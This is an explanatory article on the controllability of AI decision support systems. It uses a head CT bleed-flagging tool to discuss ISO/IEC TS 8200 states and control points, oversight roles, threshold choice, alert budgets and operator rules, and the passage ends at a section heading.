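# Controllability of AI decision support systems

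## What a decision support system is and what controlling it means

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, a warning or a recommendation for a decision that the person then makes. The term comes from business computing, where such systems help managers with problems that change quickly and are hard to specify exactly. It now also covers many AI systems. For example, an air traffic controller receives an alert that two flights are on conflicting paths, or a doctor receives a probability that a scan shows bleeding, and in both cases the person still has to act. Controllability, roughly as the international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the word, is the property of a system that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how it functions. An alert has a maker, an owner and a recipient, and under this definition it is still far from obvious which of them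 should be able to change it, or how much that would help them.

### Supporting a decision and making one

A decision support system leaves the decision to a person, while a system that decides alone acts on its own output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that does both, an automated insulin delivery system for people with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, often while the patient sleeps. For meals, it only recommends a dose, and the patient accepts it or enters another. The patient can also suspend the automation, but the background function is still not decision support, because on an ordinary night the device delivers insulin without anyone deciding on it first.

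US law draws a comparable line for medical software. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision support functions from the legal definition of a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists the criteria, two of which bear on the distinction. The software must be intended to support health professionals or give them recommendations. It must also be intended to let them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. The test concerns intent, and a busy doctor may still rely on the advice almost entirely. The exemption also covers less than the everyday term does. FDA regulates as devices some tools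 that advise clinicians, including those that check head scans for bleeding.

### A tool that flags bleeding on head CT scans

A hospital might run such a tool on its head CT scans. The software analyses each scan for acute bleeding inside the skull, gives the scan a score, and flags it to a radiologist if the score passes a threshold. In a similar case that Gaube and colleagues work through in detail, the tool also marks suspect regions on the image and moves flagged scans up the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. The radiologist keeps the authority to interpret the scan, write and sign the report, and call the neurosurgeons.

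Products on the market look much the same. A tool cleared in March 2026 detects acute infarct (brain tissue damaged by a blocked blood supply). FDA (2026) compares it with an older product, Rapid NCCT Stroke, which flags suspected bleeding and notifies clinicians through the hospital's image archive, by email or on a mobile device. Clinicians who receive a notification remain responsible for reviewing the full images. The newer tool can move a scan up the queue but never down, and its maker warns that the absence of a flag does not rule out an infarct.

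The radiologist who reads the scan is the user. The hospital's informatics team, which connects the tool to the image archive and configures it, is the operator. A senior radiologist who audits past decisions for patterns of error is the overseer. These are roles, as Gaube and colleagues stress, and one person can fill two of them. A radiologist who rejects a wrong flag and then reports that the tool keeps making the same mistake is both using the system and overseeing it. The vendor that trained the model and the patient, who will probably never see the score, are further removed from the tool's daily use.

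There are four things these people might want to control.

One is the content of the output, meaning the score and the marked regions. The vendor mostly controls this, since its model produces both.

Another is when the tool raises a flag, which depends on the threshold. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance data, gives figures for detecting bleeds into the brain's fluid-filled ventricles on thinly sliced scans. At a threshold of about 0.015, the tool caught 95.9% of the bleeds and correctly left 90.9% of the clear scans unflagged. At about 0.052, it caught 90.4% and left 97.4% unflagged. If 50 scans in 1,000 show such a bleed, the higher threshold would miss about three more of them and spare the radiologists about 60 false flags. The confidence intervals are wide, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the direction is certain because raising a threshold can only remove flags. The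 hospital has to decide whether catching three more bleeds is worth 60 more false flags. On thicker slices, the lower threshold caught 92.3% of the bleeds, so a change in how technicians acquire the images can alter the tool's behaviour even if the threshold stays the same.

The hospital must also decide who receives the flag, whether the radiologist on duty, the stroke team or someone at home by phone. Somebody must also be able to decide whether the tool runs at all. In the case Gaube and colleagues describe, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the conditions where it has made errors and reports the problem to the vendor.

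This tool moves scans up the queue without a radiologist's prior agreement. A human makes the final diagnosis, but the software partly determines the order in which patients' cases reach a human.

### The system, the decision and the patient

"Keeping control" of such a tool can mean three things, any of which can hold while another fails. Control of the system means that someone can stop the tool or change what it scores, flags or sends, and that the tool then behaves accordingly. Control of the decision means that the radiologist's report follows from the radiologist's own judgement, and that the radiologist is really free to accept or reject the flag. Control of the outcome means that the hospital can bring about what it wants for the patient, which is prompt treatment if there is a bleed and no treatment for a bleed that isn't there.

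The informatics team can have full control of the system and still weaken the radiologists' control of their decisions. Suppose the team lowers the threshold to catch more bleeds, and the tool works exactly as configured. The radiologists now receive many more false flags. Some start to dismiss flags unread, while others, short of time, look more quickly at unflagged scans because the missing flag reassures them. Gaube and colleagues list both alert fatigue and this kind of unwarranted reassurance among the known risks.

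The reverse case is also common. Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, a tool that FDA (2026) cleared in June, uses a locked algorithm to outline and measure bright areas that may be blood on head CT scans. A physician who thinks one of the areas is something else can remove it from the total on the screen, but the edited total stays in the local viewer and does not go back to the hospital's image archive. The physician is free to reach any conclusion about the patient but has almost no control over the system.

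The *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* covers a study in which software reordered the radiologists' worklist without their knowledge. For non-urgent scans that the software flagged as abnormal, the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19. Patients with urgent findings presumably benefited from the speed, although a faster report is only a step towards better treatment. The radiologists read every scan without seeing the software's verdict, so they were as free as before in their diagnoses. But they could not object to the new order because they did not know about it, so control of the software lay only with whoever ran it.

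Even when the hospital controls the system and the radiologists control their decisions, the system may not bring the hoped-for benefit. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested a commercial triage tool prospectively on nearly 10,000 head CT scans from 2021. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, the tool improved neither the radiologists' detection of bleeding nor the time they took to report it. Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* reports that specificity, the share of clear scans that the radiologists correctly called clear, was 99.8% without the tool and 99.3% with it. The average turnaround for scans with bleeding was 147.1 minutes without the tool and 149.9 with it. Radiology Business describes this as an increase, but the difference is only 2.8 minutes.

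How much effect a tool has depends partly on the setting. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compares how long flagged and unflagged scans waited before a radiologist opened them. Among outpatients, the average wait was 70 minutes for flagged scans and 674 for the rest. In the emergency department it was 72 minutes against 85, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably because half of the emergency scans were opened within about 15 minutes anyway, so a flag had little delay to remove. An operator could therefore configure the tool identically in both settings and greatly reduce outpatient waits while barely changing emergency ones.

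There is less evidence about patient outcomes. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection* of brain bleeds includes a single-hospital study in which the average stay of patients with bleeding fell from 10.92 days before the hospital adopted a triage tool to 9.62 days after. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital between the two periods.

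A hospital that promises "the radiologist always has the final say" has promised control of the decision, but it has not said who can change the threshold or whether patients do better.

### Control, explanation and accuracy

Two other properties are often treated as control. One is explanation, which tells a person why the system produced an output. Suppose the tool marks the region that triggered a flag, and the radiologist sees that it has mistaken a harmless calcification for blood. The radiologist can then reject the flag with confidence, but knowing about the mistake does not prevent it on the next scan unless someone can retrain the model, change a setting or restrict the tool's use. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate monitoring, which depends on information, from intervention, which depends on the power to change something. They regard transparency as a possible precondition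 of effective oversight but warn that it guarantees neither understanding nor reliable intervention.

People can also control a system that doesn't explain its output. The infarct tool that FDA cleared in March only reports that a scan looks suspicious, and its maker does not intend it to direct attention to any part of the image, but a hospital can still take it out of service. The legal criterion about reviewing the basis of a recommendation requires an explanation, and software could meet it without having any settings that users can change.

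*Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports high accuracy on emergency brain scans, with a relative decline during night shifts. Neither finding shows whether a hospital can control the tool. If the informatics team can set a different threshold for the night, or switch the flags off after midnight, the hospital can act on the decline. If the team can do neither, the hospital can only warn the staff. A mediocre tool with good controls may be easier to use safely than a better one without them, though the controls will not make its scores more accurate.

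### Timely, informed choices

Boardman and Butcher define human control as "the ability to make timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems" so as to enable the best possible operational outcomes. The definition, quoted in Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, came from NATO work on military AI, including systems that give recommendations to people.

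Boardman and Butcher's NATO team divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose among the available courses of action, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. With the head CT tool, nobody in the hospital has a high degree of all six. A radiologist on a night shift is free to choose and understands the patient's situation, but has little time and can barely affect the tool's behaviour. The informatics team can change the configuration, and can take a week to do it, but never looks at a patient. The senior radiologist who audits the results may understand how the tool tends to behave better than either, but usually learns of an error after the report has gone out. Boardman and McNeish write that when the people formally in charge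 lack the time, understanding or means to affect a system, they have only an illusion of control and carry responsibility for effects they could not have changed.

The description needs some care outside its original military setting, because much of that debate concerns weapons that act on their own, whereas the CT tool sends a message and waits. The part about timely, informed choices that influence the system still applies well. The reference to the best possible outcomes is hard to apply, because a hospital can make timely, informed changes to its tool and find, as in Birmingham, that its reports don't improve.

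### Where people disagree

On an engineering view, a system is controllable if its makers have built in functions that let someone outside it stop or adjust it. Others hold that users and operators should be able to shape the recommendations, for instance by changing a threshold or amending the advice. Advocates of human oversight, the deliberate monitoring of a system by people who can intervene to reduce its risks, emphasise having a person who can overrule it. On an organisational view, control belongs to the institution that decides where a system may run and who answers for it. However, Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, caution that control and oversight are distinct and that policy debates often conflate them.

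Each view depends on facts that remain in dispute. It is uncertain how closely a system's output matches what the person steering it asked for, and whether people who can overrule recommendations reject the wrong ones and keep the right ones. It is also uncertain whether being able to adjust a recommendation gives people real control over it or only makes them feel better about using it.

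## The view that control is built into the system

On the engineering view, people's control over a system depends first on what its makers built into it. A hospital can appoint an overseer for its head CT tool and write a policy for suspending it, but the policy is useless unless a person has some way to stop the tool, either in the tool itself or in its connections. The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) sets out this view in detail and offers guidance on design and use to any organisation that develops or runs AI systems.

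### Two conditions

The specification defines controllability as the property that lets an outside agent intervene in how a system functions, a definition taken from an earlier vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. This agent, the controller, is an authorised human or possibly another piece of software. In the engineering sense, controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when the two differ.

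ISO/IEC give two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show the controller enough of its state, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, for the controller to control it. It must also be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state must change as a result. The CT tool meets the first condition if the informatics team can look up whether it is running and at which threshold. It meets the second if the next scan with a score of 0.03 no longer triggers a flag after the team raises the threshold from about 0.015 to about 0.052.

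Neither condition requires anyone to understand how the model arrives at a score. ISO/IEC point out that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. Both conditions are also easier to test than a radiologist's independence of judgement. Before the tool is used on patients, the informatics team can change a setting, run some old scans and check whether the flags change.

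Timing also supports the engineering view. If the vendor left out a separate threshold for thick slices, the hospital probably cannot add one after buying the tool. ISO/IEC therefore want designers to work out, during design and development, which states a system can be in and which of them people will need to reach.

They also treat a controllable AI system as two systems joined together, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. On this account, an AI system does not control itself. The separation is useful in practice because a switch outside the model should still work when the model's scores are meaningless.

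### States and changes of state

A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation. The CT tool's threshold can take a continuous range of values, but its designers would group the possibilities into a few states, such as "running with the approved settings" and "suspended". ISO/IEC recommend that every state should mean something to the organisation's work and last long enough for people to test it. Qualified people should be able to observe it, for example in a log, and a defined set of operations should lead to it. (Control theory turns this last idea, reachability, into a mathematical definition of controllability.)

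A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe. In an out-of-control state, the system cannot receive or cannot execute instructions, perhaps because of a broken connection, a defect, a lack of resources or a security problem.

A system can fail without being unsafe. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI component wrongly predicts a repayment risk and blocks a loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but ISO/IEC do not conclude that it has entered an unsafe state. The applicant may disagree, so whether the system is unsafe depends largely on whose unwanted consequences count. A system can also be unsafe while running exactly as configured, as when the CT tool misses more bleeds on thicker slices than the hospital meant to accept.

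These definitions are hard to apply to a classifier. Read strictly, they leave the CT tool with no safe state while it runs, because it misses some bleeds at either threshold. Suspending it isn't clearly safe either, since scans with bleeds then wait their ordinary turn. The hospital therefore has to choose an error rate that it will treat as safe. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that designers cannot determine in advance everything a deep learning model may output, so unidentified states can always exist.

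A system's state can change because a controller gives an instruction, the system detects that a set condition holds, or an outside event forces the change. The system first starts the internal operations the change requires. It may then go through a period of adaptation, in which its surroundings react and it adjusts to them. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI-based vehicle system that speeds up. Air and ground resistance change, and the stability program compensates until the vehicle reaches its new speed. Radiologists also react when the informatics team lowers a threshold on the CT tool, some of them by dismissing flags unread. Nothing in the tool compensates for that, so somebody at the hospital has to notice it.

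If a change fails, a system can return to its original state and either retry the change or stay there. Side effects are harder to undo. When a hospital restores the old order of its worklist, it can't undo the delay to scans that have already waited for hours.

### Control points and the people who hold them

A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control. It can be a function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. For example, the informatics team may need the threshold and the list of recipients to reduce false flags at night, but not the off switch.

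A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points, sometimes with a confirmation, and disengages by releasing them. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the points and another takes them over, without anyone having to change a setting.

ISO/IEC allow for control through purpose-built facilities and through ordinary functions that happen to be useful for it. For example, a hospital whose tool lacks an off switch could stop sending it scans from the image archive.

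The table applies these terms to the CT tool, supposing that the vendor has given the hospital a threshold setting and an off switch.

| State of the tool | How people can see it | Control point | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running with the approved settings | Settings page | Threshold setting | Informatics team |
| Running as configured but missing too many bleeds (unsafe) | Comparison of flags with signed reports | Threshold setting, or a rule that keeps some scans away from the tool | Informatics team, usually at the request of the senior radiologist who audits the reports |
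| Sending flags to the wrong people (unsafe) | Delivery log | List of recipients | Informatics team |
| Suspended for some or all scans | Notice to the radiologists | Off switch, or the connection to the image archive | Informatics team, on the clinical lead's decision |
| Cut off and unable to receive instructions (out of control) | Missing status signal | None in the tool until the connection returns | Nobody; the informatics team can only repair the connection |
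| Running a new version of the model | Version number | Software update | Vendor |

The last column does not include the radiologist who reads the scans. The physician who removes a bright area from the total in Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity does have a control point, but it affects only what the screen shows.

The out-of-control state is the easiest to overlook. ISO/IEC list three ways for a controller to observe a system: asking it for parameter values, receiving signals from it, and watching its physical behaviour. Watching works well enough for a vehicle, but a CT tool sends no flags either when it finds no bleeds or when it has lost its connection, so radiologists on a quiet night cannot tell which has happened. The tool would need to send a regular signal that it is working, and somebody would need to notice when the signal stopped.

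### Costs and tests

According to ISO/IEC, controlling a system uses time, space, energy and materials, and can also affect the surroundings. If only one engineer can suspend the CT tool and is asleep at home, the time needed to suspend it includes the wait for that engineer.

Handing over control can itself cause problems. Ideally, a transfer is reasonably quick and simple and interrupts both the system and the controller as little as possible. ISO/IEC warn that either side may be uncertain about what is happening during a transfer. In the hospital, the night engineer may believe that the day team has already suspended the tool, while the day team believes it left this to the night engineer.

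ISO/IEC consider control effective when the controller can achieve a specific purpose with acceptable side effects, uses the correct span of control, and finds that the control works as intended. They divide controllability testing into verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose. The contents list of TS 8200 includes functional and non-functional testing under verification and a clause on retrospective validation under validation.

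The informatics team could use a batch of old scans to verify that the CT tool sends nothing while suspended and applies a new threshold from the next scan onwards. Validation is harder, because the hospital wants to know whether a radiologist who sees the tool going wrong at 3 a.m. can get it suspended before it does much damage. Old scans can't show this, but a drill or a review of past incidents might.

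### Why oversight needs it

ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight. An overseer can monitor a system only if it shows its state, and can step in only if it accepts instructions. If a CT tool accepts no instructions, a senior radiologist who notices it making the same mistake repeatedly can only warn colleagues.

The view that control is built into the system is less convincing when a person overrules a single recommendation. A radiologist who rejects a wrong flag doesn't instruct the tool or change its state. They write a different report, which they could do even if the tool had no control points. People need built-in control to change how a decision support system behaves, but they can overrule one recommendation without it if the recommendation arrives as a message they are free to ignore. They don't have that freedom when software reorders their worklist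 without telling them.

ISO/IEC distinguish this kind of controllability from user controllability, a term in ISO/IEC 25059, their quality model for AI systems. User controllability is part of usability and emphasizes the interface through which a controller acts, while TS 8200 deals more with the functions behind the interface. If only the vendor's engineers can change the threshold, by typing commands, the function exists but the radiologists can't use it. A well-designed slider on the radiologists' screen would be useless if moving it didn't change the flags.

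ISO and IEC also set aside the sense of "control" used in their risk management standard, ISO/IEC 23894, where it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. A hospital's rule against using the tool on children's scans would be control in that sense, even if no setting in the software enforced it.

### What transfer means when a person already decides

According to ISO/IEC, TS 8200 covers the what and how of controllability and does not presuppose "who or what is in charge of the controlling". This makes the specification usable in a hospital, a bank or a factory. But a CT tool that only the vendor can adjust, from another country, can satisfy both conditions even if the hospital's staff can only disconnect it.

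The conditions don't test the controller's judgement either. If the informatics team sets the threshold so high that no scan can pass it, the tool will accept the instruction and carry it out perfectly. The requirement of acceptable side effects should rule this out, but the specification leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

The first condition also guarantees less than it seems to. The tool can display its threshold, version and status without revealing that it is wrong about a patient, because a wrong score looks the same as a right one. Control as ISO/IEC defines it requires a comparison with the expected output, and for a head scan the best available reference is the radiologist's report. Until someone collects the reports and compares them with the flags, the informatics team can move the threshold but has little basis for deciding whether to raise or lower it.

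TS 8200 mentions recommendations among the things that AI systems produce, but it focuses mainly on systems that act. Its title refers to "automated" systems, and its introduction warns of unwanted consequences when an AI system may decide or act without external intervention. Handover matters a great deal in such systems, since a driver who takes over from an automated vehicle has to start driving at once. A radiologist who receives a flag from a decision support tool has no control to take back, because the radiologist has been making the diagnosis all along.

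The concept of transfer of control is still useful here. ISO/IEC defines it broadly, as a change of controller in which control points pass from one agent to another, and both agents can be people. At the hospital, the vendor hands over the threshold setting to the informatics team at installation, and the team may hand over the off switch to an on-call engineer every evening. If the clinical lead who decides on suspensions goes on leave, somebody else has to take over that authority. A hospital that had to list who holds each control point at each hour would probably find that nobody holds some of them at night.

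A handover from machine to person also occurs wherever a decision support system acts by itself. When the hospital suspends the CT tool, the radiologists again decide the order of their worklist. A patient who suspends the automated insulin device has to take over the background dosing, and has much less time to do so.

These terms cannot describe a person who gives up control without any handover. If a tired radiologist begins to accept every flag without looking properly at the scan, the tool's state does not change, and the same people hold the same control points. The specification's measures therefore show no change, even though the hospital has lost much of its control over the decision.

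A defender of the engineering view can reply that ISO/IEC claim only that oversight needs controllability, so a badly overseen tool with excellent controls is not a counterexample. This is a good reply, except in the case of the single override. Under this reply, though, a hospital can use a tool's test results to establish that someone is able to stop and adjust the tool, but it still has to find out whether the right person will do so in time.

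### Newer drafts on human oversight

Standards bodies are now drafting documents about the people as well as the functions. The draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The ballot on the draft closed in February 2026, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July. The data sheet also listed ISO/IEC 25059 as under development, presumably because a new edition is being prepared, since TS 8200 already referred to that standard in 2024.

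The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a February article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, described a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards committee has since split that document into three parts.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the logging part, would help with the first of the two conditions. The draft requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Events can include changes in a system's state or in the accuracy of its predictions. An expected change that doesn't occur also counts as an event. A log could therefore record that the CT tool's status signal didn't arrive, which the radiologists could not have worked out from the absence of flags.

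The part on human oversight is closer to the radiologist's situation than TS 8200 is. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Safe state transition would also fit in TS 8200. In the AI Act, disregarding and overriding apply to a system's output, so they suit a person who receives one recommendation at a time. The draft also has clauses on reaction time, on overload, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. The committee probably included these clauses because it did not think the four functions were enough.

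The part on human oversight is still a draft. According to BSI's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN published the German edition on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had agreed on exceptional measures to make the standards for the AI Act available by the last quarter of 2026. However, the logging part went out for comment in May, more than two months before the German edition of the oversight part, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The European standard on human oversight therefore looks unlikely to be finished before the end of 2026.

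## The view that users and operators should shape the recommendations

The draft European standard on human oversight lists ways to disregard, override or reverse what a system produces. Many researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, think this is not enough and want users and operators to be able to shape the advice itself. Recommendations are often partly right, and a person who can only accept or reject them cannot keep the good part.

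Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, object to interfaces that make people accept or reject a suggestion "as a whole". People who receive a ready-made suggestion rarely think analytically about it, so they follow some wrong advice and ignore some right advice. They also tend to agree with a system on some points and disagree on others. For example, a graduate admissions reviewer might agree with the system's assessment of an applicant's grades but think it undervalues the applicant's research, and an "accept" button gives the reviewer no way to express that.

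Clinicians seem to adopt part of an AI recommendation when they can. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) compares clinicians who received AI-based treatment recommendations with attending physicians who decided without AI. In 36 decisions, the AI-assisted clinicians did not fully agree with the majority of the attendings, and only six of those decisions completely matched the AI's recommendation. Often the clinicians had adopted part of it. They could do this because a treatment plan has several parts. A radiologist or hospital that wants to shape a flag on a head CT scan needs another way to do so, because the flag can't be adopted in part.

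Few of the systems that researchers test let users shape the recommendations. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 experiments and divides them into 131 sequences of interaction. In 67 of these, people saw the AI's answer together with the case, and in 28 they saw it after first giving their own answer. Only nine let users adjust what the AI produced, three of them in healthcare and none in finance. The review's search ended in June 2023 and covered experiments, so products on the market may differ.

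There is also a commercial motive, since people may use adjustable systems more. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found this with adjustable predictions in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. The view also rests on a broader principle. Xu (2026) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that people must keep leadership and ultimate authority even over AI systems that work more like collaborators than tools. For example, a radiologist who has the final say on every scan but receives the same bad flags every night has authority but little leadership.

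Users and operators may want different things. A radiologist may want fewer interruptions, while the hospital wants fewer missed bleeds. Who controls the recommendations therefore matters as much as how they control them, and the methods below give control to different people.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest change is to the threshold, which the operator can move without touching the model's scores.

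If the scores are calibrated, so that about 30% of scans scored 0.3 turn out to show bleeding, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose a scan has the score p. If the tool flags it, the flag is a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If the tool doesn't flag it, the tool has missed a bleed with probability p. Flagging has the lower expected cost when p × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), and rearranging this gives the rule:

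warn when p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the hospital doesn't have to measure the harm of either error on its own.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the choice is between two thresholds. The higher one finds 40 of the bleeds and raises 60 false alarms. The lower one finds 47 and raises 190, or almost 19 more false alarms for each extra bleed found. Count each false alarm as one unit of harm. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the higher threshold is better, because its ten misses and 60 false alarms total 150 units, while the lower threshold's three misses and 190 false alarms total 217. If a miss is 30 times as harmful, the totals are 360 and 280, and the lower threshold is better.

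Hospitals can partly measure the effects of false alarms and misses. In one study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, the median reading time was 1 minute 14 seconds longer for scans that the software had falsely flagged as showing bleeding. At that rate, the 130 extra false alarms would take up about 2 hours 40 minutes of radiologists' time. The harm from a miss depends on what happens to unflagged scans. If radiologists read every scan anyway, a miss usually means a delay, which may be a few minutes in an emergency department and many hours in an outpatient clinic, so the same hospital could sensibly use a different threshold in each.

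Operators and clinicians often choose from a list of options. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes PREDICT, a programme in which the clinical team sees a table showing, for several thresholds, the number of alerts, the share that are correct and the share of cases caught. The team can also start from the number of alerts it will accept for each true one, such as two or three. In the invented example, the higher threshold raises 2.5 flags for each bleed it finds and the lower one raises five, so a limit of three would rule out the lower threshold.

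*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If the staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the software can alert on at most 1.7% of the scores. The budget is based on what the staff can handle, so it can give a different answer from the cost formula, which is based on the harm that errors do. A unit that has used its two alerts, for instance, may still have a patient for whom a third would be worth the interruption.

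The designers of a hospital system that ran live from November 2024 to January 2025 deliberately aimed for fewer unnecessary alerts, and as a result the system raised no alert for four in five deteriorations. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that, among 2,625 patients, the amber alert caught 20% of deteriorations and 45% of amber alerts were correct. The stricter red alert caught 14%, with 60% correct. NEWS2, an established bedside score, caught 38% at its lowest tested threshold, but only 16% of its alerts were correct.

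Thresholds are most likely to be wrong when developers set them without looking at the model's scores. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports such a mistake. The system's configuration file contained a fixed threshold of 0.72 that its developers had not derived from anything. Only 621 of 160,748 held-out time windows passed it, and it caught 4.3% of the windows that preceded a deterioration. Under the cost formula, a threshold of 0.72 implies that a false alarm is about two and a half times as bad as a missed deterioration, which presumably nobody believed. A threshold of 0.153, derived from the model's scores, caught 35.2% of the windows that preceded a deterioration.

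The same score can also mean different things in different models. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* tested several models at a threshold of 0.5. One raised alerts for 7.1–7.6% of the cases without kidney injury, and another for more than 98.6%. Operators can often correct the scores without retraining the model by fitting a rising curve that maps each old score to the frequency observed at that score. For the deep learning models, this reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by 76–94%. A threshold chosen for the old scores will no longer suit the new ones, so the operator has to change it at the same time.

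The share of alerts that are false also depends on the patients. Most emergency patients who have a head CT have no bleeding, and *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that around 40–50% of alerts in such unselected groups are false. Bleeding is much more common among trauma patients, so if a hospital with unselected patients copies a trauma centre's threshold, a larger share of its alerts will be false than at the trauma centre, even with identical software.

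It is less clear that individual users should set thresholds. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) describes an early system that detected meeting requests in emails and gave users a slider for trading false alarms against misses. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight users tried a tool for sleep specialists that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Five of them wanted a different threshold, four higher and one lower, but six of the eight opposed a slider, including at least three of those who wanted a change. The study suggests two or three vetted presets instead, though eight people are too few to settle the matter.

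A threshold isn't always necessary. In a simulation, *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact* (Baruah and Rathore, 2026) orders the whole reading queue by calibrated probability of bleeding. Someone still has to decide how to weigh a long wait against a high score.

### Correcting inputs and asking what if

A user can also change what goes into the model by correcting errors in the record. In one hospital's data on children with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recorded body temperatures went as low as 10°F, an obvious error. A nurse who notices such an entry can correct it, and the model then produces a new score for that child. The nurse doesn't need to know anything about the model to do this, and the correction stays in the record for everyone who uses it later.

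In a what-if question, the user enters a false value to see how much it affects the recommendation. The review of 105 experiments found five studies in which people could do this. In one, users changed a defendant's details and watched the prediction of reoffending change. A user might discover this way that a recommendation depends almost entirely on one doubtful entry, and then check that entry.

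The danger is that users will mistake the answer to a what-if question for a fact about the world. Researchers have found models that predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients earlier and more intensively. A doctor who asks such a model "what if this patient had asthma?" will see the predicted risk go down. The answer correctly describes how the model behaves, but it would be a terrible guide to treatment. Users can also ask about rare combinations of inputs, for which the model has little data, or keep changing doubtful entries until they get the score they wanted.

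What-if questions suit models that use a table of facts about a person. Radiologists can't usefully edit the pixels of a CT scan, although they could ask for thinner slices or run the tool again on a better image. Both kinds of input change affect only the current case. If the model misjudges every asthmatic patient, somebody has to correct each recommendation separately or change something other than the inputs.

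### Rules laid over the model

An operator can add rules to a decision support system without changing its model. A rule may keep certain cases, such as children's scans, from reaching the model, or it may suppress, add or redirect the model's warnings. Because the rules act on the model's input or output, they also work when nobody at the hospital can inspect or modify the model.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* simulated a rule that silences repeat alerts. The model calculated a new risk for each child in intensive care every 1, 2 or 12 hours, and after an alert the software stayed silent about that child for 0, 12 or 24 hours. If a child's hourly score stays above the threshold for a whole day, the staff receive 24 alerts without the rule, two with a 12-hour silence and one with a 24-hour silence. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical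 Decision Support* describes a similar approach, which merges alerts into episodes. When set to catch 90% of the critical time windows, its model produced roughly 12 alerts for each correct one, and the paper reports that merging reduced the number of alerts by an order of magnitude. Merging didn't require a better model, and it reduced alerts by more than most hospitals could hope to achieve by adjusting a threshold.

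Suppose a rule silences alerts for 24 hours after the first one. A child whose first alert was about breathing may develop a different problem six hours later, and the software would not alert the staff. An operator who adds a rule after every complaint may also end up with rules that cancel each other, and with many that nobody remembers the reason for.

Constraints are a stricter kind of rule because they limit the form of the model's answers. A common one is monotonicity, which requires the predicted risk to only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises and the others stay the same. For example, a bank could require that a better payment record never lowers an applicant's score. Developers can impose such a constraint during training or by correcting the model afterwards. It makes recommendations easier to justify to the people they affect, but it does harm if the true relationship changes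 direction. Both very low and very high body temperatures are signs of sepsis, so a model whose predicted risk could only rise with temperature would overlook children with very low temperatures.

### Editing the model

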